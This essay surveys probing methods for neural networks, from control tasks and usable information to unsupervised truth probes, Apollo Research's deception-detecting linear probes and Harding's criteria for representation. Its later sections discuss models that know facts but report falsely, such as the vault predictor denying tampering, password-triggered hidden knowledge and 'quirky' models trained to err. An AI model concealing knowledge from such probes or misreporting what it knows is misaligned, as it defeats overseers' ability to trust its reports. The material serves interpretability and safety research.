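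In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for probes, such as one that predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. They give the same probe a control task, in which every word type has a randomly assigned label, so "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 1. The network has never encountered these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97 per cent on grammar and 93 per cent on the control task has a selectivity of only 4 points. One that scores 95 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 25 points, and is much better evidence about the network despite its lower score on grammar.

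Control tasks detect when a readout memorises answers, but they may not detect when it computes them. A readout with a built-in factorising program and little capacity for anything else would do very well on prime factors and badly on random labels. Its selectivity would be high, even though it did all the factorising itself.

Description length has a similar limitation. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the network's states. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on the labels so far and use it to shorten the next block. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe needs one bit per label until it has learned the task and 0.2 bits per label afterwards. If it learns after 50 labels, the total is 50 + 950 × 0.2 =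 240 bits. If it needs 500, the total is 600 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate. The total is therefore shorter for networks that make a property easy to learn. But a factorising program needs no examples and takes up perhaps a page, so its total would still be short.

These gaps are less serious for a linear probe. It only takes a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot factorise a number, and it is limited in what it can compute as well as in what it can memorise. We can build a limit on computation into the definition of information.

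### Information that a limited reader can use

Yilun Xu and colleagues did this in 2020. Let V be a family of readers, each of which takes a state x and gives a probability to every possible answer y. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average value of −log₂ f(y | x) that any reader f in the family can achieve, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest value for readers that see no state. The usable information is

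I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can increase it.

The task with two pairs of objects illustrates this. Let Y be whether the second pair matches, and suppose that A₃ and A₄ are equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of each other. Together they determine Y, so they share one bit of mutual information with it. Let V contain only readers that take a weighted sum of their inputs and convert it into a probability. A₃ and A₄ then have zero usable information about Y. Increasing the weight on A₃ helps when A₄ is 1 and hurts equally when A₄ is 0, so no reader in V does better than giving each answer a probability of one half.

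The hand-built network turns the pair into the activations h₃ and h₄. Both are 0 if the pair matches; otherwise one is 0 and the other is 1. Their sum distinguishes the two cases, so the usable information about Y rises from zero to one bit. The information about A₃ falls from one bit to half a bit, because the inputs always determine A₃, but h₃ and h₄ reveal it only when the pair differs.

This gives a better account of the computer that deletes its images after building a model. Under Flint's definition, the computer could only lose knowledge compared with the data recorder. With a limited reader, it gains knowledge on the questions its model answers and loses knowledge on the others. Whether this is a net gain depends on which questions somebody wants to ask.

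The verdict also depends on the family of readers. The philosophy paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a probe can recover the state of the board from the activations. The researchers who trained it found that linear probes did poorly at detecting whether a disc was black or white, while slightly more complex probes did well. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes can detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and Black is to move, or if neither is true. This is the matching problem again, so a linear reader that can read whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player still can't read the colour.

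Usable information can increase without any training, however. For example, a unit with arbitrary weights, u = ReLU(0.9A₃ + 0.6A₄ − 1), is 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum 1 − A₃ − A₄ + 4u is then 1 if the pair matches and 0 if not. A linear reader given A₃, A₄ and u can therefore recover the whole bit, though nobody trained the unit to compare anything. In a wide untrained layer, many units will happen to be useful in this way.

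Comparing a network with a baseline helps to some extent. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a representation adds to what a simpler one already gives. Using an untrained copy of the network as the baseline lets us measure what training has added. But a property that training has made easier to read may still have no effect on the network's behavior.

### Looking for truth without labels

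Probes normally need labelled examples, which are unavailable where they matter most, as in the vault with undetectable tampering. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They take a yes-or-no question and write two versions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

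(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for contradictory claims. The second term keeps the probe from assigning every claim a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues also remove the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, so that the probe can't rely on detecting which word it was given. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

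Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the consistency test does not single out truth. A probe can pass by tracking any feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe answers p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and if it is odd, p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms are zero, and a probe that reported the truth could not do better.

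The proof assumes the probe can compute the feature. Linear probes often can't, so the proof alone does not show that the method fails in practice. But Farquhar and colleagues also added one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", to the end of each question, and found the probe often learned to detect the word rather than the answer. In another experiment, a character in the prompt stated an opinion, and the probe learned the opinion.

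Probes that learn from labelled examples can do much better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained linear probes on a language model's activations during honest and deceptive responses. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies deception, such as a prompt that describes a secret.

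### Information, use and misrepresentation

All of these methods ask what a reader outside the network can extract. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who later worked with Geiger and Icard on causal abstraction, also asks what the network does with the information. According to her criteria from 2023, which Geiger and colleagues summarise, a part of a system represents a property in a task if

1. it carries information about the property,
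2. the system uses this information to perform the task, and
3. it is possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

For the criterion of use, the relevant reader is the rest of the network, not a probe. This makes the choice of a family of readers much less arbitrary, because the later layers are already there. Researchers can test for use by swapping activations between runs, though the results then again depend on a choice, this time of alignment map.

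The criterion of misrepresentation requires an account of error, which is hard to give. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost implements the algorithm for the two pairs, but treats one particular pair of different objects as if they matched. The network perfectly implements another algorithm that has this mistake built in, and by that algorithm's standard it makes no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this preference, for example that simpler algorithms may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the wrong output as something to correct.

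*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible. Harding adopts it because misrepresentation should explain failure just as representation explains success. The paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so the test need not include this criterion. It also objects to making representation relative to a task, because claims about what a network represents then become less general and explain less.

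### Four hard cases

An untrained network fails the criterion of use. Its hidden states carry all the information in the prompt, and a wide layer may make much of it easy to read, but the network doesn't use that information to perform any task. A flexible alignment map can make such a network appear to use a variable, as it did with the untrained Pythia models, unless we also check that the network performs the task without intervention. Nothing in such a network counts as an error either, because its behavior doesn't depend on getting the property right.

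Suppose a network has in effect stored a lookup table of 1,000 statements, each marked "true" or "false". When it receives a listed statement, one unit takes the value of the mark, and the answer depends on that unit. The unit carries information about whether the statement is true, and the network uses that information, even though it only looks up the answer. If one mark is wrong, it seems natural to say that the unit misrepresents the statement, provided we judge the list by its accuracy and not by whether the network follows it.

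This is probably the right result for separate facts. A person who has learned a list of capital cities knows them, even though no general method would have let them work the list out. For skills, it attributes too much knowledge. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the task with two pairs using shapes and faces. If the child represents sameness in general, we would expect the child to also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. A table of shapes and faces would also fail with arrows, so its knowledge of "same" is much narrower than the word suggests.

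Encryption gives a sharper example of the difference between containing information and using it. Suppose a network stores c, which is 0 if a one-bit fact f equals a random one-bit key k, and 1 otherwise. The value c alone carries no information about f, but c and k together determine it. A linear reader still gets no information about f from the pair. If the network does not contain k, it does not know f under any of the definitions considered here. If it contains both c and k but no later layer combines them, it contains the information but does not use it.

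The difficult case is a network that combines c and k only when the prompt contains a certain password. On ordinary prompts, replacing c with its value from another run does not change the output, so a test for use does not detect the fact. With the password, the same replacement does change the output. Since Flint wanted to know what an AI system can act on, this network should count as knowing the fact even when the password is absent. But an experimenter could discover this only by finding the password or by examining the circuit that responds to it.

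The last case is a network that uses a fact internally but gives answers that contradict it. The predictor in the vault is an example if its reporter outputs that the diamond is safe. Some of the predictor's activations carry information about the tampering, which it needs to predict the video. By Harding's criteria, the network represents the tampering in the task of predicting the video but not in the task of answering questions. A single verdict for the whole network would hide this discrepancy, so it helps that the criteria are relative to a task.

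An experimenter could check this by intervening. Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who puts up a fake screen that later rips. The experimenter could copy the activations that supposedly represent the screen into a run in which nobody tampers with the camera. If the predicted video now shows a rip, the network uses these activations to represent the screen, whatever its reporter answers. The criterion of misrepresentation also separates denial from honest error. If the network wrongly expected no tampering, its internal variable would be wrong as well as its answer, whereas in a denial only the answer is wrong.

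Researchers have created such cases deliberately. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) extends the work of Christiano and colleagues with models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple probes could often recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model gave the wrong one, including for questions harder than those in the probe's training data. Linear probes can't solve such problems, so the network had probably done most of the computation. This supports the claim that the network contains the information. To show that the network uses it, researchers would also have to change the internal value for the correct answer and see whether the model's wrong answer changed too, as it should if the model first finds the right answer and then alters it.

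The experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could tell whether a probe was tracking the truth or Bob's answers. In the vault example, people can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases what they believe is true. A probe that reports what people would believe therefore matches every label, and it differs from a probe that reports the truth only when the thief has fooled everybody.
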